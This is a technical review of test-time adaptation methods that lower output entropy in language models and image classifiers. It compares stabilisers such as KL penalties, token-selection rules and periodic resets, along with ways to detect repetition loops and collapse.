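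One explanation for using short prefixes is that entropy peaks within the first few tokens of an answer and then drops quickly, so later tokens add mostly noise. Another possible explanation is that the balancing rule gives the question's text less influence as the prefix gets longer. If every position had the same entropy, going from 4 to 16 tokens would quadruple the output loss and make its contribution 16 times larger relative to the input loss.

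Adding the KL term improved the average scores, with clearer gains for Llama than for Qwen and larger gains in the dynamic mode. Xu, Yao and colleagues compare the term to a trust region, which limits how far updates can move the model. The balancing rule also worked better than fixed, equal weights on most models, again with larger gains in the dynamic mode and for Llama. They added the KL term to prevent drift and collapse, but they don't report that the model collapsed without it.

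### What kept SyTTA stable?

A penalty of 0.16 pulls only weakly, so something else is probably the main reason the adapted model stays close to the original. The learning rate is $10^{-5}$ and declines over a single pass, and only a small adapter changes. One pass over 5,000 questions takes 5,000 updates with one question per batch, but only 313 with 16. If the model moves only a short way, it hardly matters where the loss has its minimum.

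If the same paper's near-zero scores for Tent are right, those settings can't be the whole explanation, because Tent used the same kind of adapter. The version of Tent the paper follows uses 80 tokens per answer, while SyTTA uses 4 to 16. SyTTA also has the input loss, which ties the model to text that people wrote.

The prefix length looks like the most promising explanation. For *ZeroSiam*, Chen and colleagues ran Tent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rank-8 adapters and similar learning rates, but on only the first eight output tokens. The model didn't collapse, even without a KL penalty or input loss. This is only weak evidence, because the tasks were maths problems and the test sets were much smaller. Running Tent on AdaptEval with a four-token prefix would test this explanation directly.

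### Later tokens

SyTTA's penalty applies only to the prefix. In a 300-token answer with a four-token prefix, it does not directly constrain the other 296 tokens, even though the update changes the weights that produce them. The adapted model could therefore begin every answer as the original would and still get stuck repeating itself later.

Small departures also add up, because the divergence between two models over whole outputs is the sum of the token-level divergences along the adapted model's text. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer accumulates 5 nats. The static mode also measures divergence only on text that the original model wrote, so if adaptation leads the model to write different text, the penalty doesn't cover it.

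The program can check later positions without training on them. After every few updates, it can have the adapted model answer some fixed prompts in full, then compute the divergence from the reference model at, say, tokens 100 to 300. With a low-rank adapter, this doesn't require a second copy of the weights, because switching the adapter off restores the reference model.

### ZeroSiam's two branches

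ZeroSiam, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, keeps a model's output close to a second output from the same model instead of to the original. The program runs the network once, up to the final internal representation $z$, and derives two distributions from it:

- **The target branch** passes $z$ straight to the output layer, which gives $p^r$. This branch also supplies the model's actual prediction.
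- **The online branch** first multiplies $z$ by a trainable matrix, the predictor, and then uses the same output layer, which gives $p^o$.

The loss is

$$H(p^o) + \alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(p^o\,\|\,p^r) + \mathrm{KL}(p^r\,\|\,p^o)\big]$$

with $\alpha = 1$. A stop-gradient makes the program treat $p^r$ as a constant when it differentiates. The update can therefore close the gap between the branches only through the online branch.

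The predictor starts as the identity matrix, so at first the branches agree and only the entropy term has a gradient. Scaling up the predictor is then an easy way to lower entropy, since doubling it roughly doubles the logits, which is like halving the temperature. This shortcut doesn't affect the answer, because the prediction comes from the other branch, and it opens a gap between the branches that the KL terms penalise. Chen and colleagues describe the predictor as absorbing shortcuts that a very simple network can learn.

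With $\alpha = 1$, the reverse KL term cancels the entropy exactly. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$-\sum_i p^o_i \log p^r_i - \sum_i p^r_i \log p^o_i$$

For a target fixed at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the minimum is at about (0.65, 0.23, 0.12). The online branch becomes somewhat more confident than the target but doesn't collapse.

### Measurements on images

Chen and colleagues tracked two symptoms of collapse, logit vector length and centre dominance, while adapting an image classifier to photographs with artificial snow. Centre dominance compares the length of the average logit vector with that of the individual vectors, and is high when all images get similar logits. Under Tent, the logits grew rapidly and centre dominance rose. With ZeroSiam, the logits grew slowly and then levelled off, and centre dominance fell.

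In one experiment, training models only to enlarge their logits reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Larger logits don't change which class comes first for a given image, but the updates for one image changed the shared parameters and so disturbed the decision boundaries for others.

The clearest results come from images that arrived sorted by class, a hard case for entropy minimisation. Averaged over five classifiers and four groups of corruptions, accuracy was 29.0% without adaptation, 30.9% with Tent and 52.9% with ZeroSiam. For one of the classifiers, ViT-Base, the ablations were:

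| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tent | 47.3% |
| ZeroSiam | 64.1% |
| ZeroSiam with a fixed random predictor | 60.7% |
| ZeroSiam without the stop-gradient | 38.5% |

Replacing the symmetric divergence with KL gave 64.0% in one direction and 64.1% in the other. The direction made almost no difference, as expected from the first-order argument when the branches stay close together. The stop-gradient had a much larger effect.

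### Reasoning experiments

For language models, Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on four sets of maths and science problems. They updated rank-8 adapters and the predictor to lower the entropy of the first eight output tokens, with a separate learning rate for each set. Converting their percentages to numbers of right answers gives:

| Benchmark | Problems | No adaptation | Tent | ZeroSiam |
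|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 246 | 250 | 263 |
| CollegeMath | 1,200 | 300 | 290 | 315 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minerva | 272 | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 2,002 | 604 | 598 | 642 |

The paper reports an average gain of 3.94 points, but 2.5 of those points come from solving three more AIME problems. If every problem is weighted equally, the gain is 38 problems, or 1.9 points. This gain would exceed the rough limit for chance, $2\sqrt{g+l}$, if fewer than 361 problems switched between right and wrong. The researchers repeated their main image experiment with five random seeds but don't report repeated runs for the language model.

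These experiments show a modest improvement in accuracy, but they can't show that ZeroSiam prevents collapse in language models, because Tent didn't collapse in them. The measurements of logit growth and dominance cover only image classifiers, and a classifier giving every photograph the same label is a different failure from a language model repeating itself within an answer.

### Testing the theorem

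Chen and colleagues also give a proof that the entropy of the online branch stays above a positive minimum, but the proof's assumptions don't fit the experiments well.

The proof assumes that the target hasn't collapsed, meaning that every token keeps a probability of at least $\delta$. For $N$ tokens, this keeps the target's entropy above $B = -\log(1-(N-1)\delta)$ (the paper prints this with a sign error). But the target comes from the model being adapted, so the proof assumes much of what it should establish.

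The proof also requires $\alpha$ to be larger than the starting entropy divided by $B$. Both branches start with the same entropy, which can't be less than $B$, so this ratio is at least 1. The experiments use $\alpha = 1$, which therefore never meets the condition. Meeting it is impractical for a language model. With 128,000 tokens, a smallest probability of $10^{-10}$ and a starting entropy of 1 nat, $\alpha$ would have to be about 78,000.

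Two further steps in the argument are doubtful. The first requires the loss to fall at every update, but it may not, because the gradient doesn't account for changes in the target and each batch contains new inputs. The second requires a higher learning rate for the predictor than for the rest of the network, but the language-model experiments used the same rate for both.

The paper's broader claim that the design rules out collapsed solutions as minima is also too strong. If both branches give the same token a probability of 1, the entropy and both KL terms are zero. The loss can't go any lower, so this state is a minimum, although the asymmetry may make it harder to reach. When applied to classifiers that Tent had already collapsed, ZeroSiam restored accuracy for only four of seven kinds of corruption, and only if the predictor started from random values instead of the identity.

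### Can the target drift?

SyTTA's reference is fixed, but ZeroSiam's target can drift. ZeroSiam's two branches share all the layers before the predictor, so updating those layers through the online branch changes the target at the next step.

In the worst case, the target catches up completely with the online branch after each round. If the token probabilities start at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and each round minimises ZeroSiam's loss, the top token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99 in four rounds. Each round has a safe minimum, but the sequence still ends in collapse because the KL terms limit only the gap between the branches, not the distance from the original model.

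The real target moves more slowly because the predictor absorbs part of each change and the target branch doesn't use the predictor. On images, this seems to be enough to prevent a loss of accuracy over quite long runs. Over five passes through the test images, ViT-Base's accuracy fell from 47.9% to 41.3% under Tent but rose from 62.6% to 65.7% under ZeroSiam. The longest language-model test had only 1,200 problems, so it doesn't show what would happen to a service that keeps its updates for months.

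*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a compromise in reinforcement learning, a reference model whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. This reference lags behind the trained model, so a penalty for differing from it limits sudden changes but not slow ones. If the model moves by the same small amount at every update, the average soon moves at the same speed, and the penalty stops growing. Limiting the total distance from the original model requires at least one loss term that refers to it.

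## Choosing which text the model learns from

A KL penalty limits how far an adapted model can move from the original. A program can also control which text the model learns from. An entropy gradient favours the model's top token whether or not that token is right, so training on some tokens and answers makes the model worse. The program can leave these out, give them less weight, or train the model on text it did not write. Most early selection rules come from image classification. They treat confident predictions as reliable, which is risky for text because a model is also confident when it is stuck repeating itself.

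### EATA's filters

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, sorted test images by entropy and adapted a classifier on different portions of them. Low-entropy images helped most, and including very high-entropy ones reduced accuracy. Their method, EATA, therefore skips every image whose entropy $H$ is at or above a threshold $H_0$. It multiplies the loss for the remaining images by $e^{H_0-H}$, which gives confident predictions more weight. The threshold is 40% of the highest possible entropy, or 2.76 nats for 1,000 classes.

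EATA also skips redundant images, meaning those whose predictions closely resemble a moving average of earlier ones. On photographs with severe artificial noise, the two filters had these effects:

| Version | Error | Images used for updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| With the entropy filter | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| With both filters | 65.0% | 19,121 |

The entropy filter accounts for most of the improvement, while the redundancy filter mainly saves computation.

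The threshold is hard to transfer to text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 40% of the highest possible entropy is 4.7 nats, and hardly any answer has an average that high. Hu and colleagues used 0.4 nats instead. EATA still learned from 4,943 of the 5,000 questions in their test stream, so the filters removed only about 1%. Adaptation itself probably contributed, because it lowers entropy and so lets more answers through.

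A stricter threshold would not prevent loops. In the earlier example of summing and averaging, a plain answer averaged 0.80 nats per token, but only 0.09 when a loop followed it. A threshold of 0.4 rejects the plain answer and accepts the one with the loop.

High entropy is also an unreliable warning sign, because next-token entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge, or because many continuations are acceptable, as after "My favourite colour is". *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) describes EATA's successor, which separates the model's uncertainty from uncertainty in the data.

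The redundancy filter might be more useful against loops, since repeated text is redundant. But EATA compares predictions for different images, so a version for text would have to compare predictions at different positions within one answer.

### SAR's search for flat minima

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined classifiers that normalise each input separately, as language models usually do. Under severe noise, Tent led one of these classifiers to give every image the same label. As the collapse began, the gradient suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero. The researchers could not simply discard large gradients, because typical gradient size differs between models and kinds of shift.

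Their method, SAR, combines an entropy filter with a search for a flat minimum, a region where small parameter changes hardly affect the entropy. It minimises

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} H(\theta+\epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small change to the parameters $\theta$. At each update, the program moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. In a flat region, an occasional misleading update should do less damage.

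But a collapsed model can also be in a flat region. In SAR's experiment, the gradients were close to zero after the collapse. They are also close to zero in an established loop, where a small change barely affects the model's confidence. Flatness may make collapse less likely, but it can't be used to tell a good solution from a collapsed one. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), the successor to SAR, adds terms that act on the model's internal features to prevent collapse.

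### COME's "I do not know"

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) found that filtering alone didn't prevent collapse. They set an entropy threshold by hand and adapted a classifier only on the images it was more confident about. Accuracy rose briefly, then fell until the model collapsed.

COME keeps all the images but gives the model another way to reduce entropy. It treats $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$ as evidence for class $k$, where $z_k$ is the logit. With $K$ classes and a total $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, it divides belief as follows:

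$$b_k = \frac{\alpha_k-1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Here $b_k$ is the belief in class $k$ and $u$ is the belief not assigned to any class. If the three values of $\alpha$ are 10, 2 and 1, the beliefs are 0.69, 0.08 and 0, and $u$ is 0.23. COME minimises the entropy of all four numbers, so the model can also lower its loss by moving belief to $u$.

Doubling the logits would reduce $u$ from 0.23 to 0.03. COME prevents this by holding the length of the logit vector constant during differentiation, so the update can change only the vector's direction.

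A weakness of this uncertainty measure is that adding the same constant to every logit changes $u$ but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the example, doubling all three values of $\alpha$ halves $u$ to 0.12. A large vocabulary also weakens the limit on the logit vector's length. If 128,000 logits have a typical size of 2, one can rise to 100 and give its token nearly all the probability, while the others shrink by about 1% to keep the vector's length the same. Even if $u$ is large, the decoding program still has to pick a token.

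### Tokens that make later text easier to predict

*Future-Gain Guided Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, a paper at the ICML conference in 2026, proposes a rule designed for text. Its method, FG-TTL, updates the model only on tokens that come just before a drop in entropy. It scores the token at position $t$ by

$$G_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H_{t-i} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H_{t+j}$$

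where $H_t$ is the entropy of the distribution from which the model picked that token. This score, the Future-Gain, is the average entropy of the $N$ tokens before it minus that of the $N$ tokens after it. The window $N$ ranges from 2 to 10 tokens and is shorter where entropy fluctuates more.

The idea came from tracking individual tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct minimised entropy over whole answers. About 85% of the tokens had low entropy throughout, so the model had little to learn from them. Another 14.7% went from high to low entropy, and 0.2% stayed high and fluctuated.

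For each batch of eight questions, the program

1. writes the answers with greedy decoding,
2. computes the Future-Gain of each token,
3. drops tokens with entropy below 0.0001 and keeps the 20% of the remainder with the highest scores,
4. gives higher-scoring tokens more weight,
5. flattens each distribution with a temperature of $1 + 0.5H$, which weakens the gradient where the model is uncertain,
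6. updates a low-rank adapter to lower the weighted entropy.

The fifth step still lets uncertain tokens have a substantial effect, because the temperature is only 1.5 at an entropy of 1 nat.

Looking ahead makes sense given the exact gradient. Huang and colleagues showed that teacher forcing leaves out how an early token changes the distributions that follow, and the Future-Gain restores some of that information. But the Future-Gain doesn't compare the token with any alternative, so it can't show that the token caused the fall in entropy that followed.

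### Did Future-Gain work?

The version of *Future-Gain Guided Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* submitted for review compares six methods on six maths and science benchmarks with 4,231 questions in total. Its percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of right answers:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1,818 | 2,087 | 2,381 |
| Tent | 1,820 | 2,114 | 2,406 |
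| EATA | 1,830 | 2,117 | 2,406 |
| COME | 1,830 | 2,088 | 2,407 |
| TLM, which learns from the questions | 1,860 | 2,101 | 2,394 |
| FG-TTL | 1,871 | 2,139 | 2,423 |

FG-TTL gets the most right answers in total for every model, but its gains over the unadapted models are only 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. The paper reports a gain of 2.8 points for Llama because it gives the six benchmark percentages equal weight, so three more right answers on the 30 AIME problems add 1.7 points. On Llama, FG-TTL got 11 more answers right than TLM. That lead is larger than chance would usually produce only if there were fewer than about 30 questions where one method was right and the other wrong. On the four benchmarks that the ZeroSiam paper also used, where both papers report the same unadapted scores, FG-TTL got 635 answers right and ZeroSiam got 642.

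The learning rates raise another doubt, as the researchers tuned them for each dataset but don't say what data they used. For Llama, the rate was only $10^{-8}$ on grade-school maths and college maths. The AdamW optimiser usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so the 165 updates on grade-school maths would change an adapter weight by less than about 0.000002. That should hardly affect greedy answers, yet these two benchmarks account for 27 of Llama's 53 additional right answers. Either the printed rate is wrong or much of the gain comes from something else, such as rounding differences that decide near-ties.

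In the ablations, choosing tokens seems to contribute little by itself. For Llama, selecting tokens without flattening the distributions added about 4 right answers, flattening without selection added 15, and doing both added 53. Updating on a random 20% of tokens gave about 1,802 right answers, and updating on the 20% with the highest entropy gave 1,797. The paper compares these totals with the full method's 1,871, but if these runs also left out flattening, they should be compared with the 1,822 from selection alone.

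The strongest evidence of protection comes from a version of Llama compressed to 4-bit numbers. On grade-school maths, Tent reduced its accuracy from 82.0% to 64.7% and EATA reduced it to 69.5%, while FG-TTL raised it to 83.3%. A learning rate of $10^{-8}$ could hardly have caused Tent's drop, so at least some of these runs must have used other settings.

### Could the start of a loop score well?

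FG-TTL can make a model more likely to start repeating itself, because entropy usually falls once text begins to repeat. The tokens that lead into a loop have ordinary, uncertain text before them and very predictable text after them, so they get a high Future-Gain. Under greedy decoding, each of these tokens was already the model's top choice, and lowering the entropy makes it even more likely.

The method has no specific protection against repetition loops. The minimum entropy of 0.0001 removes only tokens that are almost certain. A loop that continues with odds of 729 to 1 has an entropy of 0.010 per step, a hundred times the minimum. Tokens deep inside a long loop usually score close to zero, since the text before and after them is equally predictable, but this doesn't help with the tokens that start the loop. The manuscript reports no measure of repetition, so its experiments don't show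 how often this happens.

### A confidence threshold for speech

*SLM-TTA* uses a simpler rule for its speech models. It updates only on tokens for which the model's top probability reaches a threshold, and skips the update if none do. The experiments with Phi-4-Multimodal changed 2.58 million of its 5.6 billion parameters, in the normalisation layers and part of the audio encoder. The program adapted to five recordings at a time and then restored the original parameters.

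On recordings from the "test-clean" part of LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, with added background noise, the unadapted model had a word error rate of 5.83%. Entropy minimisation changed it as follows:

| Threshold | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47% | 5.23% | 5.49% |
| 0.5 | 5.43% | 5.27% | 5.03% |
| 0.8 | 5.54% | 5.23% | 4.99% |
| 0.9 | 5.57% | 5.25% | 5.02% |

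The threshold made almost no difference in the first three steps. Between the third and fifth steps, the error rose without a threshold but kept falling with one. For this model, stopping after three steps would have achieved much of the threshold's benefit.

On other tasks, the threshold reduced the gains. For translation into English, five steps raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 1.66 points without a threshold and 1.21 with a threshold of 0.8. Accuracy on questions about audio rose from 36.11% to 36.80% without a threshold and to 36.47% with one. On recordings with echoes as well as noise, omitting the threshold also worked best, cutting the word error rate by 6.41 points from 32.73%.

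The paper suggests that a threshold works when the model is accurate enough to predict many tokens confidently, but removes too many useful updates on harder inputs. This makes it less useful as a safeguard, because the model most needs one on harder inputs. The tokens in an established loop would also pass any of these thresholds.

### Learning from the question

The program can avoid training on the model's answers altogether. TLM, the method by Hu and colleagues, lowers the perplexity of the user's question. Its loss for a question $x$ with perplexity $P(x)$ is

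$$0.1\,\frac{P(x)}{P_0}\,P(x) \quad \text{if } P(x) > P_0, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

with $P_0 = e^3$, or about 20. The first factor, $0.1\,P(x)/P_0$, is a weight that favours difficult questions, because Hu and colleagues found that these helped most and that very easy ones could do harm. If the program treats this weight as a constant, a question with a perplexity of 80 pulls on the model four times as hard as one with a perplexity of 40, for the same gradient of the log-probability. There is no upper limit, so a prompt full of typing errors or corrupted text could have more influence than any sensible question.

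This selection rule mattered less than learning from the questions at all. For Llama-3-8B, it excluded under 5% of the updates and gave relative score improvements of 0.6% to 5.1%. The program updates only low-rank adapters, which preserved the model's performance on grade-school maths better than updating all the weights did.

Like the method by Xu, Chen and Yin, TLM relies on the argument that a small step on the question also helps the answer if their gradients have a positive inner product. Hu and colleagues measured the inner product on 400 batches of 50 question-and-answer pairs and found it was non-negative in 98.75% of the batches.

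However, a batch's average can be positive even when many of its pairs have negative inner products. If the inner products for single pairs follow a bell curve and each batch averages 50 independent pairs, only about 62% of pairs need to be positive for 98.75% of batches to be positive. TLM updates on one question at a time, so many individual updates could make the correct answer less likely even if the overall effect is positive. The argument also assumes that the question contains enough information about the task. Xu and colleagues, who adapt to each prompt separately, warn that learning from the prompt alone can be ill-posed if the prompt leaves out part of the task context.

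### TLM's results

TLM raised the average ROUGE-Lsum score over the four specialist domains for all four models:

| Model | Unadapted | TLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2 | 25.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 26.1 |

Hu and colleagues describe this as an improvement of at least 20%, but their tables show gains of only 16% for Llama-2-13B on finance and for Qwen on geography. As with SyTTA, shorter answers may explain part of the gain.

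Llama-3-8B's average rose only to 20.4 when it answered questions as they arrived instead of learning from the whole dataset first. The gain in a live service should be closer to this smaller gain.

The results on general instructions are weaker. On Dolly, a set of instructions written by people, TLM raised ROUGE-Lsum by only 0.6 to 1.2 points. BLEURT, which scores answer quality with a trained model, fell from −0.80 to −0.82 for Llama-2-13B and from −0.48 to −0.52 for Qwen. This contradicts the paper's claim that TLM was better than the original models on every metric for this dataset. General instructions vary so much in topic and form that learning from one may help little with the next.

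On grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 77.6% to 91.0%. But Hu and colleagues drew the problems from both the benchmark's training set and its much smaller test set. The model may already have been trained on many of them, and learning from the question could then help it recall the solution. In the FG-TTL experiments, which used only the test set, TLM raised Llama-3.1-8B from 82.2% to 85.1%.

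TLM helps avoid loops mainly by breaking the feedback from one update to the next, since the model doesn't learn from its own answers. This holds only if the input comes from someone else. In a long conversation, the prompt usually includes the model's previous replies, so the program should leave those out of the loss.

### The rules on one looping answer

Suppose someone asks when the library opens, and the model writes "The library opens at nine, and at nine, and at nine, and at nine, and at nine". With commas as separate tokens, the answer has 21 tokens. The entropies below are invented, but they fall as the text repeats, as they do in real loops:

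| Text | Entropy at each token (nats) |
|---|---|
| The library opens at nine | 0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 1.2 |
| , and at nine | 1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.3 |
| , and at nine | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 |
| , and at nine | 0.05 at all four |
| , and at nine | 0.05 at all four |

Suppose also that the top token has a probability above 0.8 wherever the entropy is below 0.5, and nowhere else. The rules then select the following text:

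| Rule | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Tent | All 21 tokens |
| EATA's entropy filter, threshold 0.4 | All 21 tokens, because the average entropy is 0.39 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.8 | 14 tokens, 13 of them in the repeated phrases |
| Future-Gain, top 20% | "and", "at", "nine" and the next comma, where the loop begins |
| SyTTA with a four-token prefix | "The library opens at", plus the question |
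| TLM | The question, if its perplexity is above 20 |

EATA's filter would reject the correct five-token answer, which has an average entropy of 0.78. It would also reject the looping answer with one fewer repetition, which averages 0.47. The last repetition brings the average below the threshold, so the filter would accept the full looping answer.

The four tokens that FG-TTL selects have scores between 0.50 and 0.85. The fifteenth token, which is well inside the loop, scores nearly as high, at 0.46. Entropy around it is so steady that the window widens to ten tokens and reaches back to the uncertain text before the loop. FG-TTL selects 20% of the tokens, so in a longer answer it could select this one too.

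A simple remedy would be to ignore any token that completes a four-token sequence already present in the answer. This removes the last 11 tokens but keeps all four that FG-TTL selects, because they come before the first exact repeat. Discarding the whole answer is safer because the model is then not trained on the words that led it into the loop, although this skips one update.

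## Stopping, resetting and detecting loops while the system runs

Even with well-chosen text, the updates have to stop at some point. The loss can't show when, because entropy falls whether the model is becoming more confident in right answers or wrong ones. The operator therefore has to limit the updates in advance and monitor something other than entropy.

### Ten steps on one prompt

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted models on a single maths problem. Each step lowered the average entropy per token over a batch of 64. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six maths, logic and coding benchmarks had risen from 29.2% to 51.1%.

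The loss fell steeply during those ten steps, and the average maths score peaked at about the same point. After that, the loss kept falling while the score declined. Both curves are averages over 16 runs, so the decline wasn't due to one unlucky run. Stopping when the loss flattened would have worked in this experiment, but in *No Free Lunch* the best scores came anywhere from the start to update 60. Gao and colleagues leave a stopping rule to future work.

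Other researchers use correct answers to decide when to stop. In their maths experiments with label-free rewards, Zhang and colleagues stopped each successful run at its peak validation accuracy. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that, when training used the majority answer as the reward, the majority answers were right less and less often before the model's performance dropped sharply. Detecting this earlier warning sign also requires the correct answers.

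Gao and colleagues also found that entropy minimisation increased the skewness of the logits, which is positive when a few values lie far above the rest. This "rightward shift" fits the gradient formula. They argue that the shift is beneficial because it gives the model more high-probability paths, but this is hard to reconcile with a loss that concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Skewness doesn't help with deciding when to stop either, because it is another measure of confidence.

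With identical settings, the average maths score differed by up to a factor of two between random seeds. Sampling the training answers at a higher temperature gave better scores on average, while a temperature of 0.5 gave more variable scores and a higher maximum. Gao and colleagues chose 0.5 for their final results for that reason, so 51.1% is probably closer to a lucky run than to a typical one.

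The prompt is also unlabelled only during training. To choose it, the researchers looked for a problem that the model gets right about half the time, which they can't know without the answer. (The problem they print, about wind pressure on a sail, has a listed solution of 12.8 miles per hour, but the correct value is 12.7.)

Contamination might also have explained the earlier gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B can recite many test problems. For the ICML 2026 version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, the researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Entropy minimisation on one prompt for about ten steps again improved performance in maths, logic and coding. Memorised test problems can't explain that model's gains, although better formatting or shorter answers still could.

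The 2025 paper shows much smaller gains on other models, and some losses:

| Model | Before | After training on one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 49.3% | 44.5% |

A sensible precaution is to run the labelled pilot test with several random seeds and choose a number of updates at which every run beats the unmodified model.

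### Returning to the original weights

Resets limit the damage if that number is too high. If the program resets after each input, the model never learns from more than one prompt. Resetting after each domain, as in the SyTTA experiments, lets it learn from thousands of related questions, but requires knowing where each domain ends, which is difficult in a service that receives mixed questions. Resetting at fixed intervals avoids that problem.

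Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested fixed intervals on image classifiers. They built streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. Their method, RDumb, uses EATA's filters and restores the original weights every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. Average accuracy on an older, shorter test and on the new streams of medium difficulty was:

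| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 1.4% |
| EATA's filters alone | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA with its penalty on weight changes | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

The filters alone weren't enough on the longer streams, though they had seemed to be on the shorter test. RDumb did better than the more elaborate methods on the longer streams.

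Resets did little harm here because the classifiers adapted quickly. Their accuracy peaked after about 200 updates and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Resetting every 500 to 2,000 updates gave between 46.0% and 46.7% accuracy, while resetting every 125 updates gave 42.1%.

RDumb can be less accurate than no adaptation. With one type of classifier on the hardest streams, its accuracy was 8.0%, compared with 9.3% without adaptation. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply right after each reset. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) presents a method that beat RDumb even when RDumb reset exactly when the domain changed.

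In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) object that periodic resets ignore the actual risk of collapse and erase knowledge that may be useful later. Their method determines when to reset and which parts of the model to restore. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) triggers resets with drift scores based on entropy or KL divergence, and gained 2 to 3 points over RDumb on streams of a million images. An entropy trigger is riskier for language models, because low entropy can mean either a good answer or a loop.

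### Long streams of generated text

No published study appears to have tested entropy minimisation with resets on a language model over a comparably long stream. The closest experiment is in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026). It trains models to predict the text they have just written, not to minimise entropy, but in both methods each update changes the text used for the next one.

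The models generated 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens, with one gradient step after each chunk. At intervals, the researchers measured the loss on separate human-written passages. For comparison, they ran the same models but discarded the updates on generated text.

At the end, the smallest model's loss on human text was 3.01 nats per token higher than the comparison's, a perplexity about 20 times as high. The gap was 6.00 nats for the mid-sized model and 0.40 for the largest, which has 3 billion parameters. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the text instead, over 98% of the damage to the two smaller models disappeared. Learning from generated text therefore did little harm by itself, and most of the damage came from the feedback.

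Luo and colleagues tried several remedies on the smallest model:

| Remedy | Remaining gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.01 |
| Reset every 32 updates | 1.92 |
| Repetition penalty during generation | 0.88 |
| Reset every 8 updates | 0.17 |

RDumb's interval would have been useless here, because the whole stream contained little more than a hundred updates. But on streams of human text, where learning was useful, resetting every 8 updates preserved only 44% of the improvement.

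Human text can also interrupt the feedback. Replacing 33 of the 105 generated chunks with human text at even intervals left about 6% of the damage, while replacing 33 chunks in bunches left about 60%. A service that answers short questions from many people is therefore probably safer than an agent that works alone for hours.

Luo and colleagues' own method, Settlement, applies each update provisionally, measures the loss on human-written text that the update didn't use, and discards the update if that loss rises. With the smallest model, Settlement kept only 22 of 936 updates proposed on streams of the model's own text, and the model finished 0.07 nats above the comparison. On a stream of human text, Settlement kept 89 of 113. The same check could be applied to entropy updates and needs only unlabelled human-written text from the intended use.

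### Measuring failure without labels

The simplest way to detect a loop is to measure the share of four-token sequences that have already occurred in the same answer. The looping library answer has 21 tokens and therefore 18 four-token sequences, of which 11 (61%) are repeats. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model's repeated share reached 99% when it learned from its own text and was 2% when it discarded those updates.

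These shares depend on length, because longer texts naturally reuse more phrases. The fair comparison is with the unmodified model on the same prompts, over the same number of tokens. Each measurement covers only some failures:

| Measurement | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or distinct sequences | Loops | The same fluent reply to every question |
| Output length and missing end-of-text tokens | Loops that reach the length limit, answers that stop too early | Short loops, fluent collapse |
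| Similarity of answers to different questions | Collapse | Loops that differ between questions |
| KL divergence from the reference model | Drift | Loops that the reference model would continue too |
| Loss on human-written text | General damage to the weights | Damage on subjects outside that text |

None of them detects confident errors. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, adaptation raises the probability of Sydney from 0.55 to 0.98, with a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the original distribution. The divergence would be the same if Sydney were the right answer and the change were an improvement, so telling the two cases apart requires checked answers.

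The system should measure how far the model has moved from its starting point by comparing outputs instead of weights. In one of Luo and colleagues' comparisons, learning from human text improved the model even though it moved the weights about twice as far as learning from the model's own text. Press and colleagues found that the weights of their classifiers grew very large only after accuracy had collapsed.

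Averages can also mislead. Late in the streams, learning from a passage of looping or otherwise degraded text raised the smallest model's loss on human text by a mean of 0.75 nats but a median of only 0.006. Four of the 24 source sequences accounted for every increase above 0.5 nats. An alarm should therefore count the bad answers instead of relying on an average.

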